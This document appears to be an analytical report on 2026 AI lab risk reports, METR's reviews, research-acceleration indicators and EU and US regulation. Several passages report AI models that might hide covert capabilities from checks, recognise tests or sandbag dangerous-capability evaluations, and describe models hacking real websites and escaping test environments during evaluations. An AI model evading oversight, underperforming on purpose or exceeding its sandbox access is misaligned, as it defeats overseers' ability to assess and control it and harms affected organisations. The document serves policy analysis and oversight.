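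The reports can also go out of date quickly. A report can be 30 days out of date when it is published, and the next may be six months away, so its information can be seven months old before it is replaced. *Over eight months of progress in two* (2026), a LessWrong post, estimates that the length of software tasks AI can complete has been doubling about every three months. At that rate, task length grows about fivefold in seven months. Anthropic reduces this problem by publishing a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model.

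### February: a survey of 16 people

Anthropic's February 2026 *Risk Report* rated the risk of catastrophe from automated research as "very low". It focused on Claude Opus 4.6, then the company's most capable model, and listed five kinds of evidence.

| Evidence | Result for Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| Hard software problems from a public test | Solved 21 of 45 on average |
| First internal set of AI research tasks | At or near the maximum on most tasks |
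| Second internal set of AI research tasks | Scored 0.613, above the 0.6 limit for ruling out the skills of a junior researcher |
| Pace of improvement across models | Roughly steady for a year, with low confidence |
| Staff survey | Nobody thought the model met the threshold |

Only the first test left much room for higher scores, and it measures software repair, not research. The second internal set still gave a usable score, but that score was past the threshold, so Anthropic could no longer use the test to show that the model fell short of a junior researcher. It had to rely mostly on the survey instead.

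Anthropic asked the 16 employees whether the model, given better software and tools, was more than 50% likely to be able to replace an entry-level researcher within three months. According to the report, none of them thought so. They said the model couldn't manage a vague, week-long task and didn't know enough about the organisation to set priorities. The argument was that a model that can't replace a junior researcher is far from automating all of AI research.

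The same employees estimated that the model raised their productivity by 30% to 700%, with a median of 100%, or a doubling. The threshold concerns the pace of progress, not productivity, but the figures suggest that AI was already changing the work substantially without replacing anyone.

### METR's objections

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. The lowest answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so someone who put the chance at 0.1% would have ticked the same box as someone who put it at 45%. Sixteen identical answers therefore can't support a rating of "very low". METR recommended adding an option such as "below 1%" or letting people give any percentage.

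Five of the 16 had at first chosen a higher answer, which implied more risk. Anthropic contacted them and concluded that they had either been thinking of an easier threshold or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. But it followed up only with those five, so anyone who had misread the question in a way that understated the risk kept their answer. METR saw no sign of strong pressure on the five, though it had only summaries of the conversations.

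One of the five never directly answered the question. METR (2026) explains that Anthropic had counted this missing response as a "no". In fact, 15 people put the chance below 50% and one didn't say. METR expected Anthropic to correct the count.

The survey's wording may also have influenced respondents. Its title named the safety level it was meant to rule in or out, and the main question appeared under a heading about capabilities "that we don't expect to see". METR also doubted that employees can accurately judge AI's effect on their work, because of the results of its own randomized trials with software developers.

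METR's most important objection was to Anthropic's inference that the risk was low because AI could not fully automate research. Progress could become much faster if AI did all the engineering, experiments and analysis, even if people still chose the direction.

| Branch | What Anthropic offered in February |
|---|---|
| AI gives researchers modest help | Taken as the present situation |
| AI greatly speeds up research, but people still direct it | A chart of steady progress, held with low confidence |
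| AI automates research fully | The survey and the research tests |

Anthropic would probably reach the middle branch first, and its threshold already covered that branch, since the policy counts a dramatic acceleration as well as full replacement. The chart was the report's only relevant evidence, but the report didn't explain what would follow if the chart was wrong. It said only that if Anthropic became less confident about the model's limits, future risk reports would have to be more comprehensive.

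### Why METR still agreed

METR accepted that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, even though it thought the report failed to establish this. It would probably have disagreed if it had relied on the original report alone. But since the model's release, METR had tested it, and the public had used it for months without any credible report that it was automating a dangerous field of research.

An invented example shows how the outside evidence could be decisive. Suppose an evaluator starts with a 20% chance that the model can automate such research. A survey like Anthropic's would give a reassuring result 90% of the time if the model can't do this, and 60% of the time if it can. Months of public use would certainly pass without a report of such automation if the model can't do it, and 10% of the time if it can.

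| Evidence considered | Chance that the model has the capability |
|---|---|
| None | 20% |
| The survey | 14% |
| The survey and months of public use | 1.6% |

The survey barely changes the estimate, because its results would probably have been reassuring whether or not the model had the capability. If the model did have it, people using the model would probably have noticed, so public use changes the estimate a great deal.

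But this kind of evidence comes too late for a decision about release. By the time METR shared its finished reviews with Anthropic on 27 April, Anthropic had announced a much stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, to which METR's verdict didn't apply. According to hugobowne's *Autonomy Threat Models*, Mythos Preview beat the best human performance on every task in Anthropic's automated research tests, which were now saturated. Anthropic surveyed 18 people this time and was less confident in its verdict than it had been for any earlier model.

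Anthropic's power to veto METR's review also limits what outsiders can conclude from it. Anthropic allowed publication and removed nothing. METR wants to limit this power to removing sensitive information. A critical review that Anthropic could have blocked is fairly credible, but readers can't know whether the company would have allowed a harsher one.

### August: a higher rating and less confidence

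In its second report, published on 14 August, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from models acting against human intentions from "very low" to "low". The rating for automated research also rose to "low". ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) describes that rating as unchanged, but the February report's formal verdict was "very low".

Anthropic's wording makes this mistake easy to make. The February report rated the risk from automated research "very low" in its summary table and conclusion, but also called it "low for the time being" and described the risks from all its main threats as "low". In June Anthropic (2026) corrected the summary of a system card, which had rated the alignment risk "low" when the body of the card rated it "very low". Seven weeks later it raised the rating to "low". As thezvi points out, neither term seems to have a strict definition, so a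 reader can't tell how much more risk the new rating implies.

Axios noted that Anthropic was also less confident in its verdict on automated research than it had been in earlier reports. A risk rating and the company's confidence in it are separate pieces of information. A company might rate a risk "low" because it has good evidence that the risk is low, or because it has found no evidence that the risk is higher. The second rating is more likely to change.

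A third rating changed, both for the present and for February. Anthropic discovered that the automated filters that help stop people using its models for chemical or biological weapons had had a gap for eleven months. Because the February assessment had assumed safeguards that were partly missing, Anthropic raised its rating of that month's risk from known weapons of this kind from "very low" to "low". Correcting the rating in public was good practice. The error shows that a wrong assumption about safeguards can go unnoticed for as long as one about capabilities.

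### A new test made from old problems

To replace the saturated tests, Anthropic built CoBench from technical problems that its staff had already solved. According to thezvi, a model's score is the share of these problems whose underlying cause it can find. Anthropic removed the problems that Mythos Preview could reliably diagnose, and judged that a model able to fully replace Anthropic's researchers would score about 85%.

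| Model | CoBench score |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 54.8% |
| Mythos 5 | 50.3% |
| Model 2, for internal use only | 62.8% |

All three scores are below the line, and the test can still register improvement. But removing the easier problems lowers every score. Suppose Anthropic started with 100 problems and removed 40. Model 2 would solve about 38 of the remaining 60, and if it could also solve the 40, it would have solved 78% of the full set. Its score of 62.8% is therefore not the share of researchers' problems that it can solve, and the result depends on whether 85% is the right line for this selection of problems. The test also covers only one part of research, because it asks for the cause of a known problem and leaves out choosing what to study.

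The substitute measures give different estimates of how large a step Model 2 was. Its CoBench score is 8 points above that of Mythos Preview and 12.5 above that of Mythos 5. On Anthropic's capability index, which puts the results of many tests on one scale, it was only 1.5 points ahead, which thezvi estimates is about a month of progress. thezvi suspects that Anthropic trained Model 2 mainly for internal work, which would explain a high score on internal problems and a modest one on a general index. If so, the index understates the kind of ability that matters most for speeding up research.

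### A middle branch, partly written

The August report partly answered METR's main objection. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic reported that Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code the company added to its products and systems, and that AI had made its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast. Anthropic therefore placed itself in the middle branch.

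Anthropic described the threshold as a possible early warning, not proof that the danger had arrived. It was most concerned about a feedback loop in which AI improves AI so quickly that one year brings the equivalent of a 1,000-fold to 10-billion-fold increase in computing power.

In the policy's own example, a normal year brings a ninefold gain. A 1,000-fold gain is therefore about 3.1 times the normal pace, because 1,000 is 9 to the power of about 3.1. A 10-billion-fold gain is about 10.5 times the normal pace. The threshold is a doubling of the normal pace, so the danger zone begins at about one and a half times the threshold. If progress were accelerating quickly, the warning might not come very early.

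Anthropic listed four things it plans to complete before its models reach the threshold: ambitious security research, full logging of its AI development with AI checking the logs, systematic assessments of its models' behaviour, and attacks on its own safeguards that work better than those of outside testers. thezvi thinks these are insufficient and that Anthropic is not close to completing them all. thezvi also criticises the report for giving only a short list of dangers and not describing what would happen once AI starts building AI. A board would therefore learn what Anthropic intends to do in the "yes" branch, but little about how much risk would remain.

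### A conclusion that depends on one premise

The August report's argument about misaligned models has a different weakness. According to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* (2026), a LessWrong post, Anthropic divides the risk into misbehaviour it knows about and misbehaviour it doesn't, and argues that each part is small. For the unknown part, much of its argument is that it has looked and found nothing serious.

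Finding no problem is reassuring only if the tests would have detected one. Anthropic therefore starts from the premise that its models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", meaning the ability to deliberately undermine Anthropic's methods for checking and controlling them. Tests give this premise some support, because the models were poor at reasoning without leaving visible traces. But a model that was good at hiding things might also hide this ability from the tests.

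An example with invented numbers illustrates the effect of the premise. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a dangerous tendency. Suppose also that the developer's checks would reveal the tendency 90% of the time if the model can't hide it, but 10% of the time if it can.

| | Model can't hide it | Model can hide it |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a dangerous tendency before checking | 10% | 10% |
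| Chance that the checks would reveal it | 90% | 10% |
| Chance of a dangerous tendency after finding nothing | 1.1% | 9.1% |

Finding nothing cuts the estimate to about a ninth of what it was if the model can't hide its tendencies, but hardly changes it if the model can. An evaluator who thought there was a 10% chance that the model could hide them would get an overall estimate of 2.0%, and half of that would come from the unlikely case in which it can.

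According to thezvi, Anthropic acknowledges that it may be wrong about covert capabilities, and that many of its other claims would fail if it were. Readers can see from this which part of the argument matters most, but not whether the risk would be moderate or very high if that part failed. Anthropic thought its arguments probably still supported "very low" but chose "low" because it had become less certain. A separate rating for the case in which it is wrong about covert capabilities would have been more useful, because that case calls for different actions. If models can hide what they are doing, better monitoring of the same kind may not help much.

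Anthropic itself gave reasons to take that possibility seriously. *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* (Kumari, 2026) reports that the company considered it possible that models recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe and have a better understanding than expected of how people monitor them. Models might also deliberately do badly on tests of dangerous abilities.

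Checks can miss things even when no model is hiding anything. thezvi points out that in one of Anthropic's evaluations, models had unintended access to the open internet 141,006 times and in three incidents hacked real websites. Anthropic noticed only when it looked back through its records after the July incident at OpenAI. In the invented example, misses like these are a reason to doubt the 90% in the first column. If the checks would reveal a dangerous tendency only half the time, finding nothing would still leave a 5.3% chance that the model has one, even if it has no hidden capabilities.

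METR reviewed this part of the report in October 2026. Its best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. METR also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, based on examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, summarizes the review as questioning the method while affirming that the risk is low.

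As in the spring, METR agreed with the conclusion but found the case for it inadequate. A model that can't carry out a catastrophic plan isn't very dangerous even if it can hide one, so METR's reason depends less on Anthropic's premise. But this reason weakens as models become more capable. Anthropic had already relied partly on limited capabilities in an October 2025 pilot report on Claude Opus 4. A report that still relies on them should state which new ability would make the reason fail, so that people know when its conclusion is no longer supported.

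### What the substitutes can show

Both Anthropic and OpenAI accept that AI is speeding up their research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how the company is handing a growing share of AI development to AI systems. The dispute is about the size of the effect, and each substitute indicator measures a different part of it.

| Indicator | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
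| Staff survey | Which parts of the job AI still can't do | People may misjudge AI's effect on their own work |
| CoBench | Differences between models on real problems | Depends on the choice of problems and of the 85% line |
| Growth of a capability index | The pace of progress itself | Comes late and depends on the baseline |
| Tasks that AI completes unaided | How much work AI can take over | Changes with the tasks people hand over |
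| Share of code that AI writes | How widely staff use AI | Can't exceed 100% and covers only code |
| Revenue | How useful customers find AI | Mixes companies that grow at different rates |

Growth in a capability index comes closest to what Anthropic's threshold describes. But *Over eight months of progress in two* reports that Anthropic's estimates of the acceleration up to Mythos Preview ranged from 1.86 to 4.28, or from below the threshold to more than twice it. The largest figure comes from starting the new trend at Opus 4.6, after which the index grew at 67.4 points a year instead of 15.7. That trend covers only two months. Anthropic's policy requires the old trend to span at least three generations of models, but it sets no minimum length for the new one.

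A steeper trend doesn't show what caused it either. According to thezvi, Anthropic believed that AI had not caused the jump to Mythos Preview. The threshold requires both a doubling of pace and a plausible link to automated research, so even a perfect measure of pace could not show on its own that the threshold had been met.

*Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (OpenAI, November 2026) measures the automation directly. It estimates that in October OpenAI's agents completed, unaided, 46% of the research tasks given to them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. This is good evidence that AI can take over more of the work than before, and the measure still has room to rise.

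Doubling the number of tasks an AI completes doesn't necessarily double the pace of research. Suppose a researcher's whole job consisted of such tasks, and the AI finished its share instantly. An AI that did 23% of the work would make the researcher 1.3 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.77), and one that did 46% would make them 1.85 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.54). If checking each completed task took a quarter as long as doing it, the second figure would fall to about 1.5. The real effect could be larger, because AI also helps with tasks it can't finish alone, or smaller, because research includes long projects and waiting for computers.

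The average success rate also depends on which tasks researchers assign. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs and 25% of tasks that involved writing code to serve models to users. If researchers assigned only these two kinds of task and the share of monitoring tasks rose from 40% to 60%, the average would rise from 47% to 57% without any improvement in the AI. The average could also fall as AI improved, if researchers became confident enough to assign harder tasks.

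Anthropic's nearest equivalent is a figure that critic Nathan Calvin cited in October, that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI development tasks. Leading a task is different from completing it unaided, and the two companies counted different sets of tasks, so the figures don't show that OpenAI has automated more of its research.

Revenue is hard to fake. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculated that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. Todd noticed that OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, and that Anthropic was becoming a larger share of the total. Such a shift can make combined growth accelerate even if each company grows at a constant rate. For example, if one company starts with revenue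 of 90 and grows 3.5-fold every year, while another starts with 10 and grows tenfold, their combined revenue grows 4.2-fold in the first year, 5.1-fold in the second and 6.6-fold in the third.

In the spring, METR suggested also measuring how efficient AI algorithms are becoming and how much a company spends on the inputs to its research. Spending could give an earlier sign than benchmark scores, which lag behind the research. OpenAI, for example, has reported that its median researcher uses $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices. This figure shows that researchers find AI worth using heavily, but it doesn't measure how much faster they make discoveries.

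A developer can make several of these indicators more informative by holding part of the measurement fixed. Anthropic could choose the baseline for its capability index before it sees the next model's score. It could also ask a larger group the same survey question every quarter and publish the full range of answers. OpenAI could keep a sample of the March tasks out of its training data and give them to each new generation of agents. If the success rate on those tasks rose as quickly as the overall rate, the improvement would have come from the AI rather than from a change in what researchers asked it to do.

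## What do regulators require, and what do they do with the answers?

When OpenAI could not rule out that Astra was Critical, the company itself decided what to do next. The European Union's AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act give public authorities some part in such decisions. All three laws rely on documents that developers write about their own models, so it matters a lot what a developer is allowed to write when it doesn't know the answer.

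### What the EU code says about unknown outcomes

The AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which roughly means large-scale harm that only the most advanced models could cause. According to CSET, these developers must test their models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and keep the models secure. The voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* explains how to fulfil these duties. Its safety and security chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) includes four commitments that matter when an indicator is still unknown.

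The code first requires the developer to write "appropriate systemic risk scenarios" for each risk, but the developer decides how many to write and how detailed to make them. In the code, a scenario is one way the harm might come about, so it is narrower than a branch. A developer could describe five ways for a model to help someone attack a power grid without stating separately what the risk is if the model has the necessary skills and what it is if the model lacks them. The code also requires an estimate of the probability and severity of harm, but a word such as "moderate" is enough.

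Companies must also forecast their own progress. They divide each main risk into measurable tiers, based on what models can do, and include at least one tier that the model has not reached. They then estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of their models has reached. The estimates may be "time ranges or probability distributions", and companies have to explain their assumptions and uncertainties. They must review the document containing the forecast at least once a year, or sooner if they have reason to think it is no longer adequate. At the recent pace of AI progress, a forecast could be badly out of date by the annual review.

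The third commitment is a safety margin. When a company judges whether a risk is acceptable, it must allow for "potential limitations, changes, and uncertainties". The code's examples are models that improve after the assessment, tests that fail to bring out a model's full abilities, and safeguards that people get round.

The invented model from earlier illustrates the effect a margin can have. Its evaluator puts the chance that the model has a dangerous capability at 10% to 40%. Suppose the developer accepts an overall risk of up to 1.5%.

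| What the developer counts | Overall risk | Release? |
|---|---|---|
| A single estimate of 20% | 1.08% | Yes |
| The top of the range, 40% | 2.06% | No |
| The top of the range, with extra safeguards | 0.46% | Yes |

If the margin covers the whole range, the developer must add the safeguards even though nobody has shown that the capability exists. But the developer chooses both the limit and the margin, and the code requires only that the margin be "appropriate".

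Finally, by the time the company puts a model on the market, it must give a model report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules. The report has to justify the decision to go ahead and list the "reasonably foreseeable conditions" under which the justification would no longer hold. If one of those conditions occurs, the company must update the report. This is the closest the code comes to requiring a second branch, but the company doesn't have to estimate how high the risk would then be.

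Other events that call for an update include a serious incident and developments that cast doubt on whether the tests reflect real-world behaviour. For its most capable models, a company must normally file a new version at least every six months.

One shortcut in the code could go wrong when benchmarks are saturated. A company can skip some of the work for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one, and part of the proof is that the new model scores no higher on relevant benchmarks. If both models score close to 100%, the new one could meet this condition even if it were much more capable. The code reduces this risk by requiring up-to-date benchmarks, a wide safety margin and no other reason to expect more risk. An AI Office official who reads such a claim should still check whether the benchmark was hard enough to show a difference between the two models.

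### Who has signed

*The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission) lists 21 companies that have signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI has signed only the safety and security chapter. Soares (2026) notes in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that Meta has not signed. The Chinese developer DeepSeek is not on the Commission's list.

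The chapter applies to fewer companies than the number of signatures suggests, because its drafters assumed that only 5 to 15 would have models advanced enough for it to matter. The law also covers companies that don't sign, which must show in another way that they meet the same legal duties. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, companies have until August 2027 to comply for models released before August 2025, such as Claude Opus 4.

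### Is "we cannot tell" an acceptable answer in Europe?

A company that signs the code may say that it can't tell whether a model has a capability, but it agrees to "only proceed" with developing, selling or using the model if it has determined that the systemic risks are acceptable. If it has not, or if it expects the risks to become unacceptable soon, it must add safeguards, restrict the model or withdraw it, and then assess it again before proceeding.

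A company therefore has to argue either that the risk is acceptable even if a capability is present, or that the capability is unlikely enough for the overall risk to be acceptable. It doesn't have to prove that the capability is absent, which repeated testing can rarely do. OpenAI's release of Astra under restrictions fits the first argument. Its earlier notice said only that it could not rule the capability out, which would not have been enough on its own to justify a release.

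The rules on incidents are stricter about uncertainty. If a company suspects "with reasonable likelihood" that its model led to a serious cybersecurity breach, it must report this within five days, even if it hasn't established the cause. It must then send an update at least every four weeks until the matter is resolved.

However, a company doesn't need the AI Office's approval to release a model, and the office may see the evidence late. A company acting in good faith can file a short interim report first and the full one up to 15 business days later. If OpenAI had put Astra on the European market on 3 September and used the full delay, the full report would have been due on 24 September.

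### What the Commission can do

In May 2026 the Commission was still relying on AI companies to grant access voluntarily. OpenAI had offered it access to a new cybersecurity model, but Anthropic had not given it access to Mythos after four or five meetings, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. The UK's AI Security Institute had already tested Mythos.

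Since 2 August the Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents, run its own tests, order corrective steps and impose fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). A fine can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Commission can also interview a company's staff and cut off its access to the EU market, according to AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026).

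These powers form a sequence. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that a request for information comes first, and the AI Office may evaluate the model itself if the information is insufficient. Under Article 93 of the Act, the Commission can then ask for safeguards if its evaluation raises "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk. This standard is lower than proof that the model is dangerous, so the Commission can act while an indicator is unresolved.

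The Commission can fine a company for answering a request with incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. An honest "we cannot tell" is not in itself any of these, but it might be incomplete if the company withholds the test results behind it.

It is less certain whether the AI Office has enough people to use these powers. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff just before the powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). AP reported that the office was hiring another 38 people. The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter had called for 100 staff in the safety unit alone, in a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. They also wanted a team to follow developments at the most advanced companies, because nobody in the office had that job at the time.

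### The investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI

The first test of these powers came in July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face and Anthropic disclosed that Claude had broken into three organisations during security tests. Both companies told the Commission before they told the public, officials said in The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*.

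The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to AI companies in late August. Developers of the most advanced models got extra questions about systemic risk (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). In October, Euronews reported that the Commission was investigating Anthropic and OpenAI (*EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026). Relying on that report, Constantin (2026) writes in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but that the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests.

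The Commission received replies from OpenAI and Anthropic on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages*. It had asked how many incidents there had been, whether they had affected European companies, and how the two developers had changed their risk assessments since.

In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month but might wait until January. Officially, the Commission said only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies. It has not announced any finding or penalty.

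About four months passed between the incidents and the replies, so the Commission may be judging safeguards around models that the companies have since replaced.

### Does the Act cover testing?

The AI Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. Some lawyers argue that this exemption covers the July incidents, because the models were being tested when they broke into other systems.

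There are two replies to this argument. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* accepted that the Commission won't apply the rules during testing, but said the Act does apply once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as in the Hugging Face case. People who spoke to Bloomberg said the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. Article 55 of the Act supports them, since it requires developers of the most advanced models to assess systemic risks from development as well as from sale and use.

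The lawyers' reading fits the plain wording of the exemption better, but the Commission's better fits the purpose of Article 55, since a duty to assess the risks of development would mean little if it began only when development was over. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but that may not help the Commission, because both companies had meant to keep their models in isolated environments. In Anthropic's case, KultureGeek reports, a testing partner misconfigured the environment and left the models with real internet access. The answer may also depend on whether any of the models involved was already on sale.

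The dispute affects more than these two cases because an indicator is most likely to be unresolved before a model's release, as one was for Astra in August 2026. On the official's reading, the Commission could not have enforced anything against OpenAI until Astra escaped or went on sale. The code covers a model's whole life, including development, so companies that sign it may be promising more than the Commission can enforce.

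### California's SB 53

California took a different approach with SB 53, which has been in force since 1 January 2026 and focuses on disclosure. Goodwin (2025) describes it as a milder successor to SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024. Unlike SB 1047, it does not bar developers from releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

| Document | Who sees it | When |
|---|---|---|
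| Safety framework | The public, with redactions | Reviewed every year |
| Transparency report, with a summary of catastrophic-risk assessments | The public | Before a new model's release |
| Summary of assessments of risk from internal use | The state's Office of Emergency Services | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule |
| Report of a critical safety incident | The Office of Emergency Services | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent threat to the public |

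Only large developers must publish a framework and report on internal use. A transparency report must include the assessment results and whether outside evaluators took part. Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) notes that a company can do this in the system card it already publishes. The deadlines for reporting incidents come from a Brookings summary.

The summaries that companies submit on internal use cover models that the EU may be unable to regulate. Anthropic's Model 2, for example, was for internal use only, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that a framework must cover catastrophic risk from such use. But the public won't see these summaries, because California Legislature's *SB 53* lets companies submit them confidentially and exempts them from the state's public records law.

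In California, "we cannot tell" is an acceptable answer as long as it is honest. The law requires a company to publish the results of its assessments, which can be inconclusive, but doesn't require it to show that the risk is acceptable. It also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the company made them in good faith and they were reasonable at the time. A company that called a risk "very low" based on a survey that couldn't support the claim would be at greater legal risk under this rule than one that admitted it didn't know.

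The attorney general enforces the law and can seek civil penalties, for example if a company fails to publish a report or doesn't follow its own framework. The state can't order a company to hold back a model merely because a dangerous capability remains possible. But if the company's own framework says it will delay release in that situation, releasing the model would violate the framework and therefore the law. How much the state can do depends on how precise the company's promises are, and a framework that promises "appropriate" measures gives the attorney general very little to enforce.

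### New York's RAISE Act

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and its duties begin on 1 January 2027. No developer has yet had to file anything under it.

The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have forbidden developers to deploy a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. To comply, a developer with an unresolved indicator would have had to judge before release whether the remaining risk was reasonable. The version that Governor Hochul agreed with legislators dropped the ban and follows California's approach of published frameworks and reports. However, it gives companies 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with California's usual 15 days, and creates an office in New York's Department of Financial Services to oversee them.

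Both states therefore considered a rule about how much risk is acceptable and settled for rules about disclosure.

### Who bears the burden of proof?

The standard of proof sets how strong the evidence has to be. If the evidence is inconclusive, as it is by definition when an indicator is unresolved, the party with the burden of proof loses.

The standard of proof matters as much as the burden of proof. In the earlier example of a hypothetical model, restricting it had a lower expected loss than releasing it once the chance of a dangerous capability passed 12.5%. A regulator that first had to prove the capability was more likely than not could restrict the model only once the chance passed 50%. At 20%, the model would stay on unrestricted sale, with an expected loss of 20 instead of 14.

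| | EU | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force? | Yes, enforceable since August 2026 | Yes, since January 2026 | From January 2027 |
| Is "we cannot tell" enough for a release? | No, the developer must find the risk acceptable | Yes, if it is honest | Yes, if it is honest |
| Who has to prove what? | The developer justifies the release, and the Commission proves any breach | The state proves a breach | The state proves a breach |
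| What can the authority do before the answer is known? | Demand documents, test the model, ask for safeguards or withdrawal | Read reports and enforce disclosure and the company's own framework | Much the same as California |

A good reason to put the burden of proof on developers is that they have the models, the test results and the staff who understand them. If the regulator had to prove the danger, a company would gain by testing less, since results it never collected couldn't be used against it. The objection is that nobody can prove a model harmless, so a strict rule could keep useful models off the market indefinitely. The EU code largely avoids this problem by asking whether the risk is acceptable. It also appeals to the precautionary principle for risks that can't yet be fully assessed with the scientific data available. But developers decide for themselves what is acceptable, so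 the burden may be light in practice.

The AI Act uses a simpler test to decide which models carry these duties. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 calculations poses systemic risk, and leaves it to the developer to argue otherwise. This test doesn't require knowing what the model can do, which may stay unresolved for months. It relies instead on the amount of computation, which a company can estimate before training starts.

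### Fixed thresholds or case-by-case judgement?

A fixed threshold like this goes out of date. The drafters of the safety chapter warned in 2025 that hundreds of models might pass 10^25 within a few years, although the rules are meant for a handful of the most capable. They asked the Commission to raise the threshold, consider measures based on capability, and give companies a quick way to contest the presumption. A fixed threshold can also miss a dangerous model that its developer trained efficiently. To address the problem, California's law has the state's technology department advise on how the law's scope should change, according to an analysis of the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025).

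Supporters of fixed thresholds reply that regulators' judgement is easily swayed by pressure. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) argues that defining an unacceptable level of risk forces people to decide how much risk they will accept, and that fixed tiers make clear when stronger precautions are needed. Companies also know in advance what the rule will require. A regulator judging case by case might always find a reason to wait when faced with a popular product and an angry foreign government. The EU has faced such foreign pressure from President Trump, who has accused it of using its technology laws against American companies.

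Case-by-case judgement works better than a fixed threshold when the measurement is poor. If a law had adopted Anthropic's threshold of doubled progress, the estimate of 1.97 would have fallen just below it and the law would have imposed no duties. A regulator using judgement could still have asked for precautions.

The EU code uses a fixed number to determine who must report and each company's own tiers to determine what that company must do. This is a sensible division, because a mistake about who reports creates some paperwork, while wrongly withdrawing a model or wrongly keeping it could do serious harm. The weakness is that tiers written by different companies aren't comparable. "Critical" at OpenAI and a threshold at Anthropic don't describe the same level of danger, so the AI Office can't easily tell which company is taking the greater risk. It could ask all companies to report against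 a few common reference points and still leave the final decision to judgement.

### Have the filings changed any decision?

No regulator appears to have said publicly that it restricted, delayed or cleared a model because of a developer's risk filing. The nearest case is the AI Office's decision to send formal requests to Anthropic and OpenAI because it found their voluntary documents insufficient. But the incidents had started that inquiry, and nothing public suggests that a risk estimate in a model report played any part.

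This is weak evidence that the filings don't matter. The Commission has had its powers for only four months, and outsiders would probably not hear if an official read a model report and persuaded a company to delay a release. The EU code requires companies to publish summaries only where needed to assess or reduce the risk, and California keeps its reports on internal use confidential.

From January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly report on critical safety incidents, with the details anonymized and combined, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. The report won't cover companies' summaries of risk from internal use, so it won't show whether those summaries are useful. To show that, the office could also publish how many summaries it received, how many listed a capability as still unresolved, and how often it asked a company a further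 question, all without revealing trade secrets.

Formal proceedings in Europe may provide better evidence. If the Commission opens them and publishes its reasons, readers will see whether it relied on the companies' own risk assessments or only on what went wrong. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the organisations that urged the Commission to use its powers early, told Soares that the first three to six months were likely to set the tone for years. The six months end in early February 2027.

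## How should the report be written so that readers do not misread it?

An official can draw the wrong conclusion from a risk report even if every figure in it is right. Psychologists have found several ways people misjudge forecasts and scenarios, and each suggests a change to a report's layout or wording. None of their experiments used a report on AI risk, so applying the findings here takes some judgement.

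### A detailed branch seems more likely

In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) describe an experiment with 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the chance of both that suspension and a Soviet invasion of Poland.

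The average estimate was 0.14% for the suspension of relations and 0.47% for the invasion and the suspension together. Both events together can't be more likely than the suspension, because every future with both includes a suspension. The invasion gave the forecasters a reason for the suspension, which made it easier to imagine. Psychologists call this error the conjunction fallacy.

No forecaster saw both versions, so none could notice the contradiction. Readers of a risk report are in the same position, because they see only the version the author chose to write.

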